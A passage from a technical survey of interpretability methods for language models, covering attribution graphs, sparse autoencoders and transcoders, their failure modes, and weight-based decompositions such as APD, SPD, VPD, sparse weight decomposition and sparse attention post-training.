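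An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections from the prompt's tokens, through the active latents, to the possible next tokens. One prompt named an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and ended after the "N" of its acronym. The model continued with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG".

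A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often still remain, so the researchers group similar latents by hand to make the diagram readable.

The differences that the researchers add back appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node affects later latents, but the graph doesn't show what caused it. In one example, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the latents for refusal. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For another prompt, the score was 0.61 in a graph made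 with a CLT and 0.37 in one made with ordinary transcoders.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. Similarly, with multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right answer, but not how it identified that answer.

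Matching outputs also doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which would give different results on unfamiliar text. They tested their graphs by changing latents in the original model. When they ablated one latent, the effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the first latent's influence on the second in the graph, so the graphs are useful for choosing hypotheses to test. But when they made the same change in the original model and the corrected substitute, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged substantially over the following layers.

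### Latents that are too narrow

Perfect reconstruction does not guarantee useful parts. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation without error, using only one active latent at a time, but would explain nothing.

A milder version of this problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one general latent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent that promoted "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had narrower latents. Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar pattern in transcoders for their small model, where the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

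A latent's label can be too broad to show that a feature has been split. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored high in an automated test because it covered every case in which the latent was active, even though it also covered many in which the latent was inactive.

In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs where both should activate. Suppose an SAE has one latent for American cities and another for New York. Both should activate on text about New York, but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the "American city" direction in the New York latent. The general latent then detects only American cities other than New York. Anyone using it to find texts about American cities would miss those about New York, the most common example. An inactive latent is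 therefore not evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information.

More latents can reduce the reconstruction error while making both problems worse. He and colleagues suspect this is why their SAEs for attention outputs preserved the model's performance less consistently with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, so size is not the only thing that affects the parts.

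### Features of the activations or of the model?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) makes the more basic objection that directions in activation space describe what the model's mechanisms read and write, but the mechanisms themselves are in the weights. Methods that look at only one layer's activations may therefore find features of the activations rather than the features the model's computations use.

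For example, a layer can compute the absolute value of a number *x* with two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), which the next layer adds together. Positive inputs activate only the first neuron, and negative inputs only the second. An SAE would find one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, because each input then needs only one active latent. Both latents would be easy to interpret. But the next layer uses only the sum, which is the same for *x* and −*x*, so neither latent is a quantity that the model uses later.

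Chughtai and Bushnaq use a similar example in which ten neurons approximate *x*², and only one of the ten dimensions matters downstream. In a large layer that computes tens of thousands of such functions in superposition, the relevant directions would be very hard to identify. The other directions would still seem related to some task, so an analyst who picked one might not notice the mistake.

Sparsity also affects how an SAE divides up a concept. Suppose an image is always a red or blue square or circle, and the model uses colour and shape separately. Separate latents for colours and shapes require two active latents per image, while latents for "red square", "blue circle" and so on require only one, so SAE training will favour the combinations. This can reverse if several colours and shapes are active at once. With three of each, separate latents would need six active latents, and combinations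 would need nine. The sparser option does not show which division the model uses in either case.

The data can also contain patterns that the model does not use. If every input (*x*, *y*) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on one too, even if the model treats *x* and *y* as unrelated. An SAE may then use many latents to describe a curve that plays no part in the model's computation.

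Readers of the post replied that researchers can change a latent and see whether the output changes, which would expose patterns the model doesn't use. This gives some evidence, but a direction that only resembles the one the model uses could pass such a test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2024) showed that an intervention can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is normally zero. If a researcher takes the direction halfway between the two axes and copies the activation's value along it from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The output changes as intended, but only because the intervention made the second coordinate nonzero.

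Another reader argued that the exact division doesn't matter. The reader said that knowing a model represents "red square" would be a great achievement, even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately, and that an analyst could reconstruct the real structure from the effects on later layers. One author replied that the same is true of raw neurons, which contain all the information with no reconstruction error, and that a decomposition is supposed to work out the right parts from the later computation. I find this reply convincing if the goal is reverse engineering, but less so if the goal is only to know what information is present.

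Another reply in defense of activations is that the same weights could be safe for sorting one kind of input and dangerous for another, so nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights without knowing what its inputs represent. This shows that studying weights also requires data, but not that activations from a single layer are sufficient.

Transcoders partly answer the original objection because they use a layer's input and output together. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider them a step in the right direction but think the standard versions have similar problems. If a layer merely rotates the curve in the earlier example, a transcoder can still learn a separate latent for each small segment. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a decomposition of parameters, with each latent's input and output directions forming one piece. This makes the two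 approaches look more similar than the dispute suggests, although a transcoder is trained only to imitate the layer's output, so its pieces need not add up to the layer's weights.

All these methods also assume that directions are the right kind of part. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether every mechanism can usefully be described using directions that each have a specific function. Chughtai and Bushnaq say they have no knockdown argument, which is why they chose the title *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

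### Usefulness on existing models

The practical case for SAEs and transcoders doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They work on models that people already use, and the original weights stay as they are. Researchers can even edit a latent without introducing the reconstruction error, by adding only the intended change to the activation:

*x*(new) = *x* + *D*(*z*(new) − *z*)

If *z* doesn't change, neither does *x*, so the model performs exactly as before when an analyst only reads the latents.

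Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, but others can reuse the result. He et al. trained theirs for the three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for several open-weights models, and Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Researchers don't need to choose the concepts in advance, but they still have to work out what the latents mean. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates that automated scores are not always a reliable guide to this.

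It is less clear whether the latents are better than simpler tools. Much of the debate concerns steering, which is done with an SAE by setting a latent to a high value. In AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, a language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. The AxBench paper concluded that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

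Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were part of the problem. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent with the tag that best predicted its activity, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. For several topics, steering Google's Gemma 2 with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. It still scored lower than asking for the concept in the prompt.

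Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, with its original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between latents and prompts mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. Their result is good evidence that a well-chosen latent has the effect you would expect from its label. But they started with the latents that had the clearest labels, and somebody who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no suitable latent. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for production.

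Lamsiyah and colleagues found less favourable results for SAEs when they compared ways to control a model's output language. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best SAE method scored 42.3, while a much simpler method scored 84.5. The simpler method averages the activations for each language and uses the difference as the steering direction. The two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but the results still give little reason to choose the SAE method.

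Results on classifying text also depend on the baseline. In one study, SAE latents did better than a classifier that used only the last token's activations. In another, their apparent advantage shrank once the baseline could combine activations from all the tokens. In both steering and classification, the simpler methods benefit when researchers know the target in advance, because they can use labelled examples to find a direction for it.

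The case for SAEs and transcoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. While tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when a question concerns a familiar name. This suggests why the model sometimes outputs false facts instead of declining to answer. They still had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" to find the circuit, because attribution graphs normally leave out inactive latents.

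## Decomposing weights after training

Chughtai and Bushnaq objected that sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations, which only show what its mechanisms read and write, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights. Parameter decomposition instead divides a trained network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and looks for a division in which only a few pieces matter for any one input.

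A small example is the network that arranges three features in a triangle in two dimensions. The first row of its matrix *W* is 1, −0.5, −0.5, and the second is 0, 0.87, −0.87. Dividing *W* by column gives three matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is active, the first piece alone gives the right output of 1, 0 and 0. Adding any share of the other two pieces doesn't change this output, because they only push the other readouts below zero, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Dividing *W* by row also gives pieces that add up to *W*, but the second and third features would each require both pieces.

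Each of these pieces has rank one, meaning it is the product *uv*ᵀ of two lists of numbers. It takes the dot product of its input with *v*, the direction it reads, and outputs *u*, the direction it writes, multiplied by the result. A matrix with two rows has a rank of at most 2, so a standard method such as singular value decomposition gives at most two pieces. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the rank, so it can separate features in superposition.

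### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted the components to add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few components as possible to matter on any given input (minimality), and each component to involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity).

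Every APD component is a full set of weights for the network, because one mechanism may extend over several layers. For example, neurons scattered over many layers might together store the fact that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in the space of all the weights would still hold this fact, and that removing that direction shouldn't affect how the network handles inputs that don't involve the colour of the sky.

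At each training step, APD runs the original network on an input *x* and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the *k* components that have the largest estimates. If θ is the original set of weights, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the components, and κ is the sum of the selected ones, the three losses are

faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and Σ *P*ᵢ

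minimality: *D*(*f*(*x* | θ), *f*(*x* | κ))

simplicity: Σ σ*ᵖ*, summed over the singular values σ of every matrix in the selected components

where *f*(*x* | θ) is the network's output with weights θ, and *D* measures the difference between two outputs. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, so with *p* below 1, the last loss approximates a count of ranks.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first was a model of superposition like the triangle, and APD found one component for each feature. The second network computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and APD found one component for each function. It did the same in the third network, whose functions spanned more than one layer. The components matched the mechanisms to within a small error.

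However, each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. APD also works only for a narrow range of settings. One setting that has to be chosen is *k*, the expected number of active components, which nobody knows for a real model. Finally, the gradients APD uses can poorly predict what would happen if a component were absent.

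*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. The method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the whole matrix. SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how far the subcomponent must stay switched on for a given input. This replaces choosing *k* and estimating contributions from gradients. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the resulting model to reproduce the original output. A penalty on the importances keeps them from being high for every subcomponent.

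SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones where APD had failed: a superposition model with an extra matrix that passes the hidden activations on unchanged, and a deeper version of the network whose functions span several layers. Each of SPD's pieces belongs to a single matrix, so the researchers also had to group the pieces into larger mechanisms, which was easy in networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

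### The five losses of VPD

Random ablations were too weak a test for language models. Without further training pressure, the researchers could choose ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken), which includes such ablations in training.

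VPD writes every weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *uᵢvᵢ*ᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder containing whatever the subcomponents leave out. The sum is therefore exact by definition, like the sum in Steerling-8B. Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a great deal of computation. VPD prevents this by always giving it a causal importance of zero, which requires the model to work with any share of the remainder present or absent.

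The importances of the other pieces come from a separate transformer, the causal importance function. It reads the activations that enter all the weight matrices and outputs a number *g* for every subcomponent at every token. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. With an importance of 0.2, its mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and with an importance of 0, VPD can remove any share of it. If *W*′(*r*) stands for all the weights after masking, the first two losses are

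*L*(random) = *D*(*f*(*x* | *W*), *f*(*x* | *W*′(*r*))), with *r* drawn at random

*L*(adversarial) = the maximum over *r* of *D*(*f*(*x* | *W*), *f*(*x* | *W*′(*r*)))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the original model's predictions, where *p* is the original model's probability and *q* is the masked model's. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so VPD keeps a set of values for *r* from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per training step to increase the divergence.

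The next two losses keep the importances low. For subcomponent *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the sum of *gᵖ* over the *n* tokens in a batch. Then

*L*(importance) = (1/*n*) Σ *Sᵢ*

*L*(frequency) = (1/*n*) Σ *Sᵢ* log₂(1 + *Sᵢ*)

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.01 still adds 0.16 to the penalty, so training pushes small values all the way to zero.

VPD adds a frequency loss, which discourages subcomponents with several unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it partly because some of their decompositions had subcomponents that seemed to have one function for strongly positive inputs and an unrelated one for strongly negative inputs. Two mechanisms that write in the same direction can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the importance loss does not favour separating them. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on eight tokens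 has the same total importance as two subcomponents with an importance of 1 on four tokens each. But the frequency terms add up to 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 18.6 for the pair, so VPD favours the pair.

The fifth loss is the mean squared size of the remainder's entries:

*L*(remainder) = (1/*N*) Σ Δ²

where *N* is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. VPD minimises a weighted sum of all five losses.

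### Two subcomponents that cancel

The masks can remove unimportant subcomponents in any combination and by any amount. Removing them all at once would be simpler, but this test can miss subcomponents that the model uses. Suppose subcomponents A, B and C contribute 5, −5 and 2 to the logit of the next word, and C always stays on.

| Share of A | Share of B | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
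| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Removing A and B together leaves the logit unchanged, so the simple test would class both as unimportant. But the model depends on each when the other is present. Under VPD, both need an importance close to 1.

Testing only joint removal also permits decompositions that have nothing to do with the model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for each training example, built to give the right output for that example alone, plus one more component that makes the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the matching component for each example reproduces every output, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. VPD rules this out because its masks can also switch on some of the other components, which would ruin the output.

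This requirement also allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output for one input and a second set explains the output for another, the model should still give approximately the right output for both inputs when both sets are on. VPD is also less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow versions, because the versions would interfere with one another. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders for the same model used more latents whenever more were available.

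An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, though. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add a little noise to a logit, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01, so that the total is zero. Random masks would typically shift the logit by about 0.09, but removing only the negative contributions would shift it by 5. Some noise of this kind is normal in a network with superposition, and no one would want to call all 1,000 subcomponents important. For their main test, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the adversary to use the same *r* for every text in a batch, so that it has to find a general flaw instead of fitting its masks to the noise on one text.

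### A language model in 38,912 pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices of its attention and MLP layers into 38,912 subcomponents but left out the matrices that encode and decode tokens. Of these subcomponents, 9,972 were in use at the end, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token.

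| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the rows except the first leave out the remainder. With every subcomponent on, the loss is almost the same as the original model's, so the remainder has little effect on typical predictions. The loss rises to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the important subcomponents stay on. At 2.94, the model gives the correct next token about 80% of its original probability, on geometric average. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave the unimportant subcomponents partly on. Many subcomponents that VPD classes as unimportant must therefore contribute a little to the predictions, and a description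 with only 205 subcomponents per token leaves those contributions out.

The adversarial test gave much worse results. It changes only how much of the remainder and of the less important subcomponents stays on, and refines the masks at each step.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the model typically gives a likely token a bit less than half of its original probability. Text that the model generated after 20 steps of adversarial search still made some sense. At a divergence of 25.3, the predictions are useless. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal, at least when a thorough search is used to find them.

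Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much a good decomposition should have. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations people are likely to perform in practice. This standard seems reasonable for someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology, because the choice of pieces would not depend on the noise in unrelated texts. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a guarantee that the pieces left out of an explanation can't affect the output.

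Many of the individual subcomponents have recognisable functions, including in the attention layers, which other methods have found hard to decompose. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so if both are sums of subcomponents, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (*x* · *vᵢ*)(*uᵢ* · *uⱼ*)(*vⱼ* · *y*)

where *x* is the current token's activation, *y* is an earlier token's, *i* runs over the query subcomponents and *j* over the key subcomponents. The model also adjusts the middle factor for the distance between the tokens. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make "is" attend to an earlier "it", though they often do so even when the two words are unrelated.

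Another pair is active on almost every token and directs attention to the tokens just before the current one. One attention head specialises in this behaviour, but the pair also has substantial weights in other heads, so ablating a single head would have missed part of the mechanism. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents had very little effect.

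### Predicting "her" and closing a bracket

A few hundred subcomponents per token are too many to study one by one, so the researchers also looked for those that matter for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this prediction alone, once with random and adversarial masks and once without either.

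| Method of pruning | Subcomponents left | Only these on | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |

The last three columns give the probability of "her". Four of the six subcomponents carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. Removing the last of these four from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other two subcomponents respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

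These six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't fully explain how the model does so. With only these six, the model gives "her" a higher probability than it does with all its weights, because the pieces that promote other words are missing. When an adversary controls the other subcomponents, the model no longer predicts "her". Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Gao and colleagues found their weight-sparse circuits with a similar search, though they replaced the missing nodes with averages instead of removing them. Even the graph with 150 subcomponents is incomplete, since the probability of "her" under adversarial conditions is below the original 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand the whole graph.

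A second prompt contains `< u , v >`, and the model gives the closing `>` a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning with adversarial masks left 158 subcomponents. Two of them, in the last two MLP layers, determine which kind of closing bracket the model predicts. Removing both reduced the probability of `>` to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely, so the model still predicted a closing symbol.

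Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention in several layers. The second layer brings some of it forward, which helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening symbol. Removing the graph's second-layer attention output subcomponents from the original model cut the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the graph instead, with only the remaining subcomponents left on, kept the probability at about 1. With adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, much closer to the original model's 0.015. This is good evidence that the adversarial test measures a real property of the model.

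These graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt:

influence of *j* on *i* = (∂*aᵢ*/∂*aⱼ*) · *aⱼ* · *gⱼ*

where *a* is how strongly a subcomponent responds, and the derivative excludes any effect that passes through other subcomponents. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone, because it replaces the nonlinear steps between the subcomponents with single numbers. It can also be misleading. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the graph may show a weak connection even if removing the source would make a large difference.

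### Rewriting one subcomponent

An advantage of decomposing weights is that each piece is part of the real model, so a researcher can edit the model by changing one. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They kept the direction it reads, *v*, and replaced the direction it writes, *u*, with one that promotes the letter "o":

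*W*(new) = *W* − (*u* + α*o*)*v*ᵀ

Here *o* is the output direction for that letter, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's response to emoticons is negative. After the edit, the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples preserved predictions on nearby tokens better than the manual edit did, but did worse on the data set as a whole. With 947 examples, the adapters did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, since they looked for a behaviour with its own subcomponents. The adapters also benefited somewhat from VPD, because the researchers used the emoticon subcomponent to select the training examples. Otherwise, they would have had to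 find and label the emoticons another way.

### Sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also divide weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but with a different idea of simplicity. Their method (SWD), published in August 2026, approximates a matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. It minimises

‖*hW* − *hAB*‖², averaged over a sample of activations *h*

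while limiting the total number of nonzero weights in *A* and *B*. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit, which reads from a few positions in the layer's input and writes to a few positions in its output.

The fitting procedure alternates between improving *A* with *B* fixed and improving *B* with *A* fixed, each time setting all but the largest entries of the improved factor to zero. The zeros resemble those in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, but SWD adds them after training. It needs no causal importance function or masks, and one version uses no data. With 75% fewer nonzero weights than the original matrix, the data-free version came closer to the original weights than the version fitted to activations (a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415), but the version fitted to activations better preserved the model's predictions.

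Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in several models, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2 Small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens to keep the increase in loss small, while the comparison methods needed about a million. They then selected units for tasks such as choosing the right gendered pronoun. At equal loss, SWD circuits had far fewer connections than transcoder circuits with the same effect on the task. This measure favours SWD, because each transcoder latent can connect to every position in the input and output. Exact factorisations with dense factors also required more connections than SWD, which confirms that the advantage comes from the zeros.

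SWD and VPD produce parts that are simple in different ways. VPD is designed to make each subcomponent irrelevant on most inputs, though a subcomponent can have thousands of connections. An SWD unit has few connections, but nothing in the objective makes it matter only rarely. SWD's sparsity also depends on the model's existing neurons and channels. If a feature's direction spans hundreds of channels, a unit that reads from only a few of them can't match it closely. Yan and colleagues caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

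Their circuit tests also replace all the units outside a circuit with their averages at once. This joint ablation could miss units that cancel each other out. It is also unclear from the results how SWD compares with VPD, because Yan and colleagues could not get VPD with its original output-matching objective to a low enough loss for a fair comparison. They instead used a variant trained to reproduce the output of the single matrix.

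Replacing the whole model was harder. When SWD replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues reduced it to 3.44 by training the nonzero weights further on text. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with about 21 million for SWD and its fine-tuning. SWD is therefore an efficient way to obtain a sparse model. However, the fine-tuning trains the weights to predict text well rather than to match GPT-2, so the result may no longer be a faithful decomposition of the original.

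### Larger models

VPD has not been shown to work on a language model with more than 67 million parameters. One obstacle is the amount of computation it requires. Based on its published dimensions, the causal importance function has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the language model. If computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text, which might require much less computation, but they have not tested this.

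Larger models will probably also need a bigger importance function, and deeper ones may need more steps of adversarial search. Several settings need careful tuning, especially the weight on the importance loss. If it is too high, reconstruction is poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. No one has measured how the number of active subcomponents, or the loss when only those stay on, changes with model size.

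Grouping subcomponents into whole mechanisms is also a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same token, but they rarely used it in their analyses. The method would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens, such as a query at one token and a key at another.

SWD has been applied to a much larger model, but only one matrix at a time. Errors can accumulate when many matrices are replaced together, as they did in GPT-2 Small, and Yan and colleagues have not reported a full replacement in any larger model.

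## Restructuring a model that is already trained

The version of GPT-2 that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned has sparse parts, but it is no longer quite the same model. Other researchers accept such a change from the outset. They avoid pretraining a new model by training an existing one further until its parts are easier to study. Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and train a sparser one alongside it. Both approaches produce a second model, and an explanation of one model may not be true of the other.

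### Closing most of the attention connections

In an ordinary attention head, the softmax gives every earlier token a positive share of the attention, so no connection is ever exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each connection. For a token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the gate *A*ᵢⱼ is

1 with probability σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), and otherwise 0

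where *q*ᵢ is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The head multiplies each attention share by its gate. If three earlier tokens have dot products of 2, −3 and −5, their gates are open with probabilities of 0.88, 0.05 and 0.01, so the expected number of connections is about 0.94. The formula for attention is otherwise unchanged, which means that the original weights can be loaded directly.

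Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise Σ *E*|*A*ₗ|, subject to *L* ≤ τ

Here *E*|*A*ₗ| is the expected number of open gates in layer *l*, *L* is the usual cross-entropy loss, and τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. To enforce the limit, they train the weights θ to minimise, and a multiplier λ to maximise,

Σ *E*|*A*ₗ| + λ(*L* − τ)

λ rises when the loss is above τ, which gives prediction more weight, and falls when the loss is below τ, which leads training to close more gates. The researchers therefore don't have to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty in advance. They also found it helpful to penalise differences between the new model's predictions and the original's.

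| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Highest accepted loss (τ) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models, GPT-2 and OLMo, finished within 0.01 of the target loss, though even such a small increase in loss can equal the effect of a lot of pretraining compute. OLMo, which the researchers trained with LoRA, also scored close to the original on several benchmarks. In the sparse GPT-2, an average attention head uses fewer than ten connections on a text of 64 tokens.

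The texts were also short, because the original OLMo can read at most 2,048 tokens at once. In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections and was about as good as the dense one at finding a fact buried in a long text (0.919 against 0.918).

### Smaller circuits in a different model

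Draye and colleagues compared circuits using activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a slightly different prompt. One prompt reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", so the next two digits should be above 63. The altered prompt replaces 1363 with 1301. They ranked the components by the effect of patching each one separately, then counted how many of the highest-ranked ones they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

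To copy a letter from an earlier sequence, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in connections is weaker evidence than the reduction in heads, because the training objective had already removed more than 99% of the connections, whereas the penalty doesn't depend on the number of heads. Ranking components one at a time can also miss redundant ones, so a more careful search might find smaller circuits in the original models.

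Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain why a head attends to a particular token, something attribution graphs normally leave out. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and gave them the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse version, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the latents for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

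With so few heads, the researchers could trace what made them attend to "large". The keys depended mainly on latents for size and opposition, and the queries on latents for text in quotation marks. On average, explaining 90% of a connection in the graph took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than in the original model. Computing these scores for a whole graph took minutes instead of hours. But this explanation describes a transcoder's approximation of an altered GPT-2, rather than GPT-2 itself.

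Draye and colleagues expect training for sparsity to change the model's circuits, and they write that preserving the original ones is not their goal. On two tasks, the most important heads in the original and altered versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40 to 50%. How much this means depends on the number of heads compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 61 would overlap by about 42%, but two random sets of 9 by only about 6%. For single connections, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

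The researchers suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their results show that a model can learn to predict text about as well with far fewer connections, but they don't show whether the original model was using the others. There is some evidence that it was. Draye and colleagues note that keeping only the strongest few connections of a trained model, without training it further, breaks its performance.

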